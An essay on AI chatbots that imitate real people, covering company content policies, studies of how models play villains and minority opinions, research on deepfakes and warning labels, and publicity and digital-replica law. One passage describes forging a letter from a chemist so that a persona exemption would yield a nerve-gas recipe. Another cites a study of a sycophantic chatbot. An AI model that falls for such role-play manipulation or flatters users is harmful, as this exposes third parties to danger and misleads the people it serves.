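General policies do prevent some out-of-character answers, though for reasons unrelated to character. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, and the question about advertising eggs on the radio rests on such a premise. Mowshowitz reports that the October version puts more emphasis on using root-level rules to prevent the exposure of private personal information, which could cover the name of the bad neighbour. The 2025 version also listed sharing inaccurate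 and potentially damaging information about a person among the errors a model might make, and an invented confession in the novelist's voice would be an example.

If a model imitating a real person invents a fondness for a brand of fertiliser, it probably doesn't break any rule against deception, harm or exposure, since the invention does that person no obvious damage. Such rules allow most opinions the person doesn't hold, so a builder who wants to prevent them has to add a separate rule.

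### What a role can change

Some of a company's limits no longer apply when the model takes on a role. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly overridden the guideline against swearing. So if the novelist swore at gates and tractors, a model imitating her can swear too.

A role can therefore widen what a model may say only where the company has made the limit a default. In its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI commits to never letting customisation override anything above the guideline level. The general policy, as defined here, includes only the limits that no role can change, so the guideline against swearing is closer to a house style.

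Builders can easily confuse the effects of a general policy with a failure to imitate the person faithfully. When an imitation of a rude man turns out polite, the builder may blame the general policy, even though that policy would have allowed rudeness. Much of the evidence on how models play bad characters concerns behaviour that no rule forbids.

### Villains and egoists

To measure how well models play characters of different morals, *Too Good to be Bad* took scenes from fiction and sorted the characters into four levels, with 200 characters at each. Each model received a profile of the character, a description of the scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. A judging model then listed the inconsistencies in the performance and rated the severity of each from 1 to 5. The score was:

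score = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of the severities) − 0.1 × (worst severity) + 0.15 × (number of times the character speaks)

A character who speaks six times, with one lapse rated 3 and another rated 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9, or 3.1.

| Moral level | Kind of character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paragon | Virtuous and selfless, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 3.14 |
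| Egoist | Puts their own interests first, without necessarily wishing harm | 2.71 |
| Villain | Sets out to hurt others, like King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

Scores fall by 0.59 in total, about as much as one extra lapse of the mildest kind would lower them. So the models can play villains, but somewhat worse than heroes, and this held for most models tested.

Almost three-quarters of the fall comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. If safety rules were the main cause, the steepest drop should come at the villains, who are likely to say something forbidden. A model breaks no rule by playing an egoist such as a landlord who raises a widow's rent because he can. The researchers attribute the fall to training that pushes models to be helpful and considerate, which seems to affect their performances even when they are told to play someone who is neither.

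Among the villains, models lost the most points on characters who were hypocritical, deceitful or selfish, and fewer on cruel ones. They did well with openly brutal characters such as Francis Begbie, the violent drunk in *Trainspotting*. In one scene, two scheming rulers are supposed to probe each other for weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults until one began shoving the other. GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, had them spar with hints and false smiles.

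If the same thing happens with real people, a model imitating a politician who ruined his rivals by charming them may portray him as a bully. Readers would still recognise him as a bad man, but they would misunderstand how he got his way.

Letting models reason before they answered didn't help them play villains. Seven models tested both ways averaged 2.59 on villains without reasoning and 2.57 with it. Skill at ordinary conversation was also a poor predictor of how well models played villains. Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top of a public ranking of chatbots but came 16th of 18 on villains.

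The results don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that safety training causes the problem. Loyal villains lost more points on average than hypocritical or deceitful ones, although only 23 villains were loyal. Loyal paragons also lost more than brave or kind ones. Some traits are evidently hard to portray regardless of their morality. All the models were finished chatbots, so the researchers could not compare the same model with and without safety training. The characters were fictional, and the models date from 2025.

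### Opinions that few people share

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, did make a comparison of that kind. They tested 45 models, including versions from before and after *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models had to predict how groups of people would divide between the options in multiple-choice questions, on subjects from moral dilemmas to gambling. The basic score is:

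score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of an even split)

The error is the share of people the prediction puts under the wrong option. Perfect predictions score 100, and a model that does no better than an even split scores 0. Suppose 90% of a group choose A and 10% choose B. An even split has an error of 40 points. A model that predicts 70% and 30% has an error of 20 points, which is half as large, so it scores 50.

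The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions where people are divided. According to Hu and colleagues, this happens because tuning makes a model better at following the instruction to simulate a group but also concentrates its predictions on fewer answers. The first effect outweighs the second in large models, which predicted better overall after tuning.

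Predictions concentrated on the most common answer are a problem for anyone with unusual opinions. Suppose a grandfather was among the 8% of his town who believed the council was poisoning the water. A model that predicts the usual answer for nearly everyone will have him trust the council, unless his letters are in the prompt. His grandson will then be talking to an imitation that is more reasonable than his grandfather was. The digital twins made the same kind of mistake about the risky vaccine.

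Models also predicted worst for groups defined by religion or ideology, whose convictions a fidelity rule would often have to protect. This evidence is indirect, because the test covers groups rather than individuals, and instruction tuning includes much more than safety training. But it suggests that an imitation can lose a person's unpopular opinions without anyone deciding to remove them.

The general policy probably allows an imitation to say that its source person distrusted the council, so a builder can counter this kind of softening by supplying the person's letters and checking whether the imitation still expresses that distrust. A fidelity checker also helps, because calling the council honest would contradict the letters.

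### When the faithful answer is forbidden

Softening matters most when the source person did serious wrong. Imagine a history teacher sets up an imitation of a railway official who scheduled deportation trains during a war. In letters he wrote until his death, the official described the passengers with contempt and never expressed regret. A pupil asks the imitation what he thought of the passengers.

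The faithful answer is abuse. Suppose the general policy forbids the model to write it. A model trained to be considerate may well express remorse instead. It might say that he only followed orders and has thought about those families every day since. The general policy permits that answer because it is polite and condemns the deportations, but the answer falsely gives him a conscience he never showed.

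The model was not allowed to give the in-character answer, so it gave a permitted one that misrepresents the person by inventing remorse. A fidelity rule is more useful here than with the tractor slogan, because it blocks that remorse and the letters provide firm evidence that the remorse is out of character.

Under both limits, the imitation can give only answers that the general rules allow and that the person might have given. When a reader asks the novelist about lambing, the rules allow nearly every answer she might have given. When the pupil asks the official about the passengers, there may be no answer that meets both limits. If so, the system has to stop speaking as him.

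The system should not refuse in character. A tactful line like "I would rather not speak of that" would suggest that the official was ashamed or discreet, when he wrote about the subject freely for years. The system can instead step out of character and tell the pupil what the letters contain.

### Why faithfulness gives no licence

If a fidelity rule can block an answer because the person being imitated would not have given it, someone might ask why the rule can't also permit an answer because the person would have given it. After all, the official did write that way, and the novelist did know the dose of poison.

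The two cases differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A poisoner is just as dangerous to the novelist's neighbours whether he got the dose from a plain chatbot or from an imitation of her. General policies exist largely to protect people outside the conversation, and imitating her faithfully doesn't protect them. A needless refusal mostly affects the reader, who doesn't get an answer.

An exemption would also be easy to abuse, since users choose whom the model imitates. Someone who wanted a recipe for nerve gas would ask for a chemist who had made it. If the chemist was known to be discreet, the user could paste in a forged letter in which he shares recipes with friends. Role-play can already weaken a model's refusals, and an exemption would make this worse. Under OpenAI's ranking, the forged letter wouldn't work, because text that a user quotes has no authority over the model.

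Even if used honestly, an exemption would depend on predicting what the person would have said, and those predictions are wrong too often to justify relaxing a safety rule.

The best opposing argument comes from history teaching. Pupils who never see the official's contempt may not understand how an ordinary clerk could do what he did, and a summary in careful modern prose makes him sound milder than he was. *Too Good to be Bad* makes a similar point about fiction and calls for training that lets models distinguish harmful content from the portrayal of a villain.

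That is a good reason to reconsider the general policy, but it doesn't require an exemption for imitations. If pupils benefit from reading the official's real words with an explanation, a model should also be able to quote them as an ordinary assistant. A company could also treat some limits on offensive language as defaults that a teacher can relax, as OpenAI does with swearing. With either change, the class could study what he wrote and would miss only new abuse written by a model in his name, which is of little use to a historian.

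### What the silences leave out

Limiting an imitation by both general rules and faithfulness to the person can mislead. Suppose the official left 400 letters, 300 about his roses and his daughters and 100 about his work. The imitation talks happily about his roses and daughters but declines most questions about his work. A pupil who chats with it for an hour would think he was a devoted father who was a little reserved about his job.

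A fidelity rule can't detect the false impression, because it applies to one answer at a time. Everything the imitation said about the roses was true and in character. The false impression comes from which true things the imitation said, and a stricter checker would narrow that selection.

The system can, however, say what it has left out. Similarly, OpenAI's 2025 Spec says that a model that can't fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly before doing what it can of the rest. Newsroom America's summary of the new version lists truthfulness about what the model does as part of honesty and transparency.

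An AI that stops imitating a person should explain why, rather than just say "I can't answer that." Users often can't see the developer's instructions, so they can't tell why the imitation stopped, and different reasons support very different conclusions about the person.

| Why the imitation stops | What the system can say |
|---|---|
| The record contains nothing | "She left no comments on laboratory-grown meat." |
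| The general policy forbids the faithful answer | "His letters describe the passengers with contempt. This service won't write new remarks like that, but it can summarise the letters." |
| The builder has excluded the subject | "The company that runs this chatbot has chosen not to cover her marriage." |

A user who got the first message instead of the second would think the official had no recorded opinion of the people he deported.

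Explaining a refusal works only if someone asks the question that triggers it. A pupil who asks only about roses will never see the message about the passengers, so before the conversation starts, the builder has to tell pupils who the official was and what he did. Explaining a refusal about a private matter, such as the bad neighbour, would give the secret away, so the builder can instead show every reader a general notice that the imitation doesn't use all of the novelist's letters.

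Imitations of some people would consist mostly of the notices. An imitation of the official that has to interrupt itself whenever a pupil raises the deportations is a bad way to teach about them, and one that talks only about his garden is worse. The teacher would do better with a model that speaks as a guide to the official's letters, because it can discuss his garden and the deportations in the same answer.

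## What listeners take an imitation to show about the person

A pupil who chats with the railway official's imitation about roses forms an opinion of the official. Experiments suggest that people treat an imitation's words as evidence about the person, often even when they know the words are fake. If people treated imitations as they treat puppet shows, an invented endorsement of a fertiliser would not affect their view of the novelist, and the case for a fidelity rule would be much weaker.

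### Why sounding right is a poor test

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, tested ChatGPT 4 Turbo, which is now an old model. They took 520 answers that 112 public figures had given on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel answers audience questions, and had the model answer each question as the person who had originally answered it. The prompt contained only the question, the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article and an instruction to mimic them in about 200 words.

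A representative sample of 948 people in Britain judged the answers. They knew that the material came from *Question Time*, but not that a model had written some of it. One group saw single answers with the speaker's name, another compared the real and generated answers side by side, and a third saw single answers with a short biography of the speaker. The table shows how much higher people rated the generated answers than the real ones, measured as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings.

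| How people saw the answers | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.66 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Side by side | 0.22 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| One at a time, with a biography | 0.28 | not asked | not asked |

The generated answers scored higher in every comparison. A d of 0.66 means that a generated answer picked at random would seem more authentic than a real one about two times in three. The real speakers were at a disadvantage because they were talking live on television, while the model could write a tidy paragraph.

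To test whether people would accept any debate transcript as authentic, whoever's name was on it, the researchers attributed some real answers to a different, randomly chosen public figure and showed that figure's biography. People rated these answers as less authentic than both correctly attributed real answers (d = 0.46) and generated ones (d = 0.71), so they were evidently considering whether the answer suited the speaker.

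However, a random swap might attribute a Conservative minister's words to a trade unionist, and a reader can spot that without knowing anything about either person's individual views. The control therefore doesn't show that people can distinguish a speaker's own views from those typical of someone with that job and party. The model had the same biography of the speaker as the participants did, so its answers were likely to fit that biography.

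The comparison of content suggests that people could not tell. Participants judged about half of the generated answers to be different in content from the real ones and only about a third to be similar. Yet similarity had almost no relation to how authentic people found the answers (a correlation of −0.16). The correlation would have been clearly positive if people had found answers closer to the real ones more authentic. This doesn't mean that half of the answers were out of character, since a politician could easily have made a different point on another night.

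People also missed large differences in style. The real speakers used phrases such as "I think" far more often (d = 1.05), and the model repeated many more words from the question (d = 1.81). In a preliminary test, a detection program distinguished the model's answers from the real ones with 89% accuracy.

Each answer received only two ratings, and the raters agreed modestly. Participants who knew the speakers well showed much the same pattern as the others, but there were too few of them to draw a firm conclusion. The experts on Dennett did better than chance, though they chose the wrong answer about half the time.

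If a reply sounds just like the novelist, that is therefore only weak evidence that she would have said it. A developer who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that sounds most like her is selecting for fluency and manner, and may reject a more accurate version because it hesitates as she did. It is safer to hold back some of her real answers and compare their claims with the imitation's.

The participants in this study did not know that a model was involved. Someone who sets up an imitation knows what went into it. Someone who uses it in a product usually knows only that it is a chatbot, and someone who sees a clip of it on social media may not know even that.

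### The person who set it up

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people who build an imitation of themselves are well placed to notice its mistakes. Fell helped 12 people in the UK build AI agents that would state their preferences about home energy. Each person filled in a survey, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description of them. In an interview that lasted about an hour, each person corrected the description, answered three test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. When the answers differed too much, Fell updated the description and ran the test again.

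The participants and their agents then separately answered questions about five new scenarios. Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, but only some agents agreed with their person on every new scenario, and others agreed on almost none. The agents never chose the neutral option, although the people sometimes did, and the agents resembled one another much more than the people did.

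In one scenario, people and their agents considered whether a company should be able to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power is scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents talked about the benefits for the grid. The interviews had not covered car charging, so the agents had no personal information to use.

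Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several causes. Participants had seen their agents answer only a few questions, and had corrected many of the errors in those answers. They knew that personal details had gone into the description, which may have made general statements seem more personal than they were, as happens with psychic readings. People also tend to like things they helped make.

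Some participants shifted their views towards those their agents expressed. One participant wanted to require households on a discounted energy tariff to use power at certain times. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to do so. The participant accepted this and said that the agent had captured their view very cleverly. An agent and a person can therefore end up agreeing because the person has changed their mind.

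The study was small, and few people have settled opinions on its subject, so some participants might have contradicted their own answers a week later. It also had no comparison group with ready-made agents, so it can't show that taking part caused the excess trust. But it suggests that if a living author approves of an imitation after trying it out for an afternoon, that approval is poor evidence of the imitation's accuracy. To test it, the author should answer new questions before seeing the imitation's answers.

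This problem is harder when relatives build an imitation of a dead person, because that person can't correct the imitation or the relatives' memories. If the novelist's niece spends weeks correcting a chatbot until it seems right, her memory of her aunt may shift towards the chatbot.

### The reader who meets it in a product

A reader who opens a publisher's "Talk to the novelist" page usually knows that a machine is answering, but builders often add a banner saying so. The best evidence on such banners comes from ordinary chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw no label during the conversation. Others saw a banner saying that they were talking to an AI, one saying that the AI was sycophantic, or one that also explained how sycophancy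 might affect them.

The plain AI banner made no detectable difference to what people thought of the chatbot (every Cohen's d was below 0.08). The two stronger warnings made people see the chatbot as less objective and its answers as lower in quality, but they had little effect on how far its advice swayed people and did not make people feel less understood.

An "AI-generated" banner would probably help the novelist's readers even less, because they want to know whether she held the opinion, and the banner doesn't tell them. A label such as "She left nothing about this subject, so this is a guess" is more useful, although the results for the stronger warnings suggest that some readers will still remember the guess as her view.

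Labelling only the guesses may also make listeners trust the unlabelled answers more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the items without warnings more credible. The effect persisted even when researchers explained their labelling policy to participants. If the same thing happens with imitations, every out-of-character answer that a checker misses will look more trustworthy because others were labelled. A builder could reduce this risk by labelling every answer with its basis, such as "from a 1988 essay" or "guess".

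### The stranger who sees a clip

Suppose a reader gets the imitation to praise a fertiliser, then records and posts ten seconds of its synthetic voice. The people who hear the clip haven't seen the banner, the reader's question or the notice about the novelist's letters. Most of the relevant experiments use deepfakes, AI-made videos that show people saying things they never said. Most imitations aren't meant to deceive, as deepfakes often are, but someone who hears only the clip is in much the same position as someone watching a deepfake.

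Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, tested how far a fake can depart from a person's known views before people doubt it. They made three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the US House of Representatives. In a plausible one, she called for the two parties to come closer together. In the others, she attacked her own party or praised the Republicans. The researchers asked 601 American participants for their thoughts on the video they watched, without mentioning that it might be fake.

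About 70% of people who saw the plausible fake accepted it as authentic, compared with 38.5% of those who saw an implausible one. The mismatch with Pelosi's real positions was a reason for doubt for 47.1% of people who saw an implausible fake, but only 5.8% of those who saw the plausible one. In an earlier experiment with 829 people, *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* (2024), participants were also more likely to doubt a fake speech because it was far from reality than because of technical glitches.

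Audiences therefore apply a rough fidelity rule of their own, which raises an objection to building one into the system. A built-in rule blocks the least plausible answers, which people are most likely to reject anyway, but lets through the plausible mistakes that people believe.

The objection works best for famous people. Most Americans know roughly what Pelosi stands for, but hardly anyone who hears the fertiliser clip will know that the novelist spent forty years opposing advertising. To most listeners, the endorsement will seem as plausible as anything else she might say.

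Even when people reject a statement, it can damage the reputation of the person imitated. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, found that implausible deepfakes of a leading Democrat were less credible than a plausible one but hurt the politician's reputation more. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a larger study by Hameleers and others with over 3,000 people in the same two countries. One fake showed Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol, and another showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, attacking immigrants. People found both much less believable than genuine speeches, yet thought less of the politicians afterwards, and supporters' opinions fell the most. The effect had largely faded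 by the end of the week.

The plausible fake of Pelosi did a different kind of damage by making her seem dishonest. Many viewers believed she had made the speech but thought she didn't mean it, and 40% mentioned her insincerity as a reason for doubt. The speech was mild and agreeable, so a fidelity rule would probably have allowed it.

### What a warning can undo

Laws that require labels on AI-made content are based on the assumption that people who know a statement is fake will disregard it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the first two, a fictional local official called John Carter appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Some participants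 were first warned that the video was a deepfake, some were warned only that deepfakes exist, and others saw no warning. A control group saw the bar video with background noise covering the confession.

The table shows the percentage of people who judged the person guilty and gave the content of the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Fake, no warning | Fake, general warning | Fake, specific warning | Control |
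|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | – | – | 53% | 12% |
| 2 (bribe) | 86% | 62% | 47% | 10% |
| 3 (eating meat) | 88% | – | 56% | – |

Participants also rated guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). In the second experiment, the average rating was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 among people who saw the fake video without a warning, and 0.62 among those who saw it with a specific warning. The warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect, but the remaining effect was substantial (d = 0.60). In the first experiment, the gap between the warned group and the control group was larger (d = 0.96).

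Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain this. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, 54% still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

Since Carter was fictional, some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story they were supposed to follow. They also knew nothing else about him. A warning might work better with a real author whose views are on record. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) suggest that warnings may be more effective when a fake clearly contradicts what a well-known person has said or done, but they did not test this.

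In their own two experiments, with 1,250 people each, a fake witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Once the effects of the other factors they varied were set aside, a specific warning explained about 13% of the variation in guilt ratings in one experiment and 6% in the other. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions, but the warning and the convictions together only halved the effect of the accusation. The person at risk here is the one accused, not the speaker. If an imitation of the novelist names the wrong man as the bad neighbour, a label on the clip will only partly protect that man.

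In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning also lowered guilt ratings for a real video of the confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. If a publisher puts the novelist's recorded readings beside the imitation of her, a notice that some material may be artificial could likewise make people doubt the real recordings.

Labels seem to help people remember what is real. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people labelled videos of real and fake statements by Joe Biden. The participants later correctly remembered 93.8% of the fakes as fake and 84.2% of the real statements as real. This is compatible with the results on guilt, because someone can remember that a confession was fake and still feel that the man is probably crooked.

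A correction that gives evidence may do more than a bare label, though the findings conflict. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fakes that suggested a scandal involving sex, corruption or prejudice, and found that a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage to the politician and sometimes eliminated it. In the study of Pelosi and Buma, fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not restore their opinions of the politicians. One possible reason is that a fact-check can clear a politician of an accusation, but helps less when viewers already doubt the video and have simply been put off by it.

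### Text, voice and video

Most imitations still produce text, so it matters whether text does less harm than voice or video. In Dan's experiment, fake videos damaged the innocent politician but text-only fakes did not. Crude edits did as much harm as AI-made videos. But Barari, Lucas and Munger's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* found deepfake videos about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites two experiments in which people found deepfakes more vivid and credible than text.

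The disagreement may partly reflect what each study measured, since a fake can do damage even when people doubt it. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed 802 Austrians a post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, with either a genuine video, the same video with a false caption, a crude edit or a deepfake. People rated the crude edit and the deepfake low in credibility, but both left them with a false belief about her, and the deepfake also harmed their view of her as a politician.

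Visible flaws don't protect listeners much either. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports three experiments in which distortions and deepfake artefacts made a video less credible but hardly affected how much people learned from it. Listeners can still come to believe that the novelist liked a fertiliser, even if the imitation of her voice sounds slightly robotic.

A builder therefore has good reason to be stricter with voice and video than with text, even though the evidence is mixed, because people can also share a recording of the novelist's voice or face without the notices that accompanied it. The builder can start each answer with a spoken disclosure, but anyone can cut it off. What the imitation says is harder to remove, so blocking the endorsement protects her better than labelling it. Someone determined to fake her can still use another model, but blocking stops readers who prompt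 the publisher's chatbot as a joke from getting a recording of her selling fertiliser.

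## What the law says about putting words in a real person's mouth

If someone posts a recording of the novelist's synthetic voice praising a fertiliser, her estate may be able to sue. In most places, her real opinion of fertiliser would matter much less to the case than whether the estate gave permission, where she lived and whether the recording misled listeners.

No single law covers imitations of real people. The relevant laws developed separately, in response to problems such as unauthorised advertisements, invented quotations and forged poems. Most of them deal with permission, deception or damage to reputation, and few have much to do with whether an imitation is faithful to the person.

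| Law | What it mainly controls | Applies to text alone? | Protects the dead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity (US states) | Permission for commercial use | Yes, if the text carries the person's name | In some states |
| Digital replica laws (US states) | Permission to copy a voice or face | Usually not | In some states |
| False endorsement (US) | Deception about a person's approval | Yes | Sometimes |
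| Defamation (US and England) | Damage to reputation | Yes | No |
| False light (some US states) | Offensive false impressions | Yes | Usually not |
| False attribution (UK) | Deception about who wrote a work | Yes | For 20 years |
| General right of personality (Germany) | Several things, including false quotations | Yes | Against gross distortion |

Because death makes such a difference, an example with a living person is useful too. Suppose a second invented novelist has the same opinions as the dead one and is still writing.

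### Permission to use a name

The *right of publicity* is a person's legal right to control commercial use of their identity. In the United States it comes from state law. It covers a person's name, likeness, voice and other identifying attributes, according to *Is This Real?*, a 2026 guide from the law firm Wiley. A company that uses the living novelist's name in a tractor advertisement without her permission violates this right even if she owns and likes the tractor.

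Since the right covers names, it can apply to a text-only imitation. A 2026 lawsuit over the writing software Grammarly may show how far it applies. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* describes how Grammarly's "Expert Review" tool gave paying users AI-generated comments "inspired" by real people, including Stephen King, Steven Pinker and some less famous academics. Some of these people were dead, and the company appears not to have sought permission from any of them.

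Investigative journalist Julia Angwin learned from another journalist's reporting that Grammarly's tool used her name, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’ Feedback* (2026). She filed a proposed class action against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on March 11, 2026. The company withdrew the tool.

Parts of the complaint sound like an argument for a fidelity rule. According to Top Class Actions (2026), it objects to "writing advice that these experts did not give" and to the company's conclusions about what Angwin would tell users. LegalReader reports that Angwin also said she was appalled by the idea of her name "giving people terrible advice".

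But her legal claims rest on New York and California publicity law and on unjust enrichment, the claim that the company profited unfairly at her expense. None of these requires her to show that the advice was out of character. A tool that predicted her advice perfectly would have used her name just as much, and she might have lost more editing work to it.

### What happens to the right after death

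In some states the right of publicity ends at death, while in others the heirs inherit it for periods that vary widely. The table shows how much would depend on where the late novelist lived in 2016.

| Her home state | How long the right lasts after death | Her estate's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 100 years | Has the right until 2116 |
| California | 70 years | Has the right until 2086 |
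| Tennessee | 10 years, then for as long as somebody keeps using it commercially | Depends on what the heirs have done with it |
| New York | 40 years, but only for people who died after the law took effect in 2021 | Has no right |

California's law also applies only to people whose identity had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died. The novelist probably qualifies, but somebody's grandfather usually doesn't. A company could sell a chatbot of him without the family's permission and owe them nothing under this law.

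In California, the right to license imitations of a dead writer is property, and the heirs who hold it don't have to use it as she would have wished. They can refuse permission for any reason or none, so they could block a careful imitation that quotes her essays even if they had already licensed a careless one to advertise fertiliser.

### Laws on copied voices and faces

In 2024 several states began passing laws aimed at AI. These laws use *digital replica*, or a similar term, to mean a computer-made voice or visual likeness of an identifiable person.

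Tennessee's ELVIS Act added voices to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses. It defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. It also makes companies liable for distributing tools whose main purpose is to copy people's voices or likenesses without permission.

California's AB 1836 requires anyone who uses a digital replica of a deceased personality in a film, recording or similar work to get permission from the heirs first. Violators owe at least $10,000. A separate California law covers contracts for digital replicas.

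The contract law, AB 2602, protects people who sign away the use of their voice or likeness. It makes a clause unenforceable when three conditions hold together:

- The clause lets a replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of how the company will use the replica.
- The person had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them.

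New York has a similar contract law, and Illinois has extended its publicity law to digital replicas. Another New York statute covers replicas of dead performers. It originally let producers avoid liability by including a conspicuous disclaimer, but the state tightened the statute in December 2025.

These laws require more informed permission, but they don't require a replica to be faithful to the person it imitates. If the living novelist signs a clause specifying that a replica of her voice will read fertiliser advertisements, AB 2602 doesn't let her out of it on the ground that she despises advertising.

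Text-only imitations mostly fall outside the replica laws. California's definition of a digital replica requires a highly realistic representation of someone's voice or appearance in a recording, image or video. "Voice" means the sound a person makes, so it doesn't cover a novelist's prose style. A chatbot that types "I swear by this fertiliser" in a perfect imitation of a novelist's sentences has not made a digital replica, but it would make one if it spoke the same words in a synthetic version of her voice.

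### The federal bill

Differences between state laws have led to calls for a national one. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone the right to authorise digital replicas of themselves. It covers computer-generated, highly realistic representations that are "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual", living or dead. As in California, the replica has to appear in a recording, image, video or transmission, so the bill would not cover a chatbot that only produces text.

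The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on June 18, 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. On September 30, Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected, so the bill did not pass. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he was worried about satire, including articles in The Onion and the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares.

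The proposed law would work much like property law. A living person could license a replica for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Anyone who knowingly published a replica without permission would owe at least $5,000 for each work, or at least $25,000 for most companies.

The heirs would hold the right for ten years after a death. They could then renew it every five years, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed that they had recently authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. The dead novelist's estate would probably need to use a special provision for people who died at least ten years before the bill became law. The estate would have to register within 90 days of the law taking effect and show authorised use in the two years before the bill passed. An audiobook read by the novelist would be enough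 if it was still on sale.

Someone who played the novelist's synthetic voice without permission could not defend themselves by announcing that an AI had produced it. This makes sense if the wrong is using her voice without permission, since an honest label ought to help if the only wrong were deceiving listeners.

Critics think the bill would suppress too much speech. In *Tell Congress*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues that it would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the privacy harms of AI replicas. Online services would have a strong reason to remove anything someone complained about, since removing it promptly would protect them from liability.

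### Parody, commentary and news

NO FAKES and AB 1836 contain similar exceptions. A news programme can play the fertiliser clip in a report about fake endorsements. A critic or scholar can use a replica to make a point about the person's work. Satirists and parodists can use one too.

Parody often depends on making someone speak out of character. Suppose a comedian makes the dead novelist's voice praise fertiliser and frozen lasagne to mock publishers who rent out dead authors. The joke works because she would never have said these things. A strict fidelity rule would block every line, but the legal exceptions would probably protect the sketch.

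Documentaries and historical or biographical works are also exempt, even if they include some fiction. Under NO FAKES, they lose the exemption if the replica creates the false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part.

This could catch a faithful imitation. *Roadrunner*, a 2021 documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain, used a synthetic version of his voice to read a few lines that he had written but never recorded. The film did not tell viewers which lines these were, so they could easily have thought they were hearing a real recording. A clearly labelled scene in which an actor playing Bourdain voiced invented opinions from a script might be safer under this exception.

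California courts have also given more protection to works that transform a person's likeness than to works that copy it. In 2001 the state's Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with realistic drawings of the Three Stooges, a comedy act, because he had used his skill to depict them literally. Two years later it protected a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains. By this reasoning, a builder who makes an unauthorised imitation of the novelist as accurate as possible may weaken their best legal defence.

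### Endorsements she never gave

The Lanham Act, the main US trademark law, prohibits misleading claims that are likely to confuse people about whether someone sponsors or approves of a product. Lawyers call this *false endorsement*. Because it depends on what the audience is likely to believe, clearly labeling the imitation can help the defendant.

The living novelist would have a strong claim against a company that ran an advertisement with her synthetic voice. She might also have a claim over text, for instance if a shop's website displayed "I swear by this fertiliser" beside her name. She would have a much weaker claim against a fan who made a free chatbot with a prominent disclaimer, because few users would think she had approved it.

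A dead person's heirs can also sue over a false endorsement. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Bob Marley's heirs against companies that sold T-shirts with his picture, because buyers might have thought that the heirs had approved them. The verdict did not depend on whether Marley himself would have liked the shirts.

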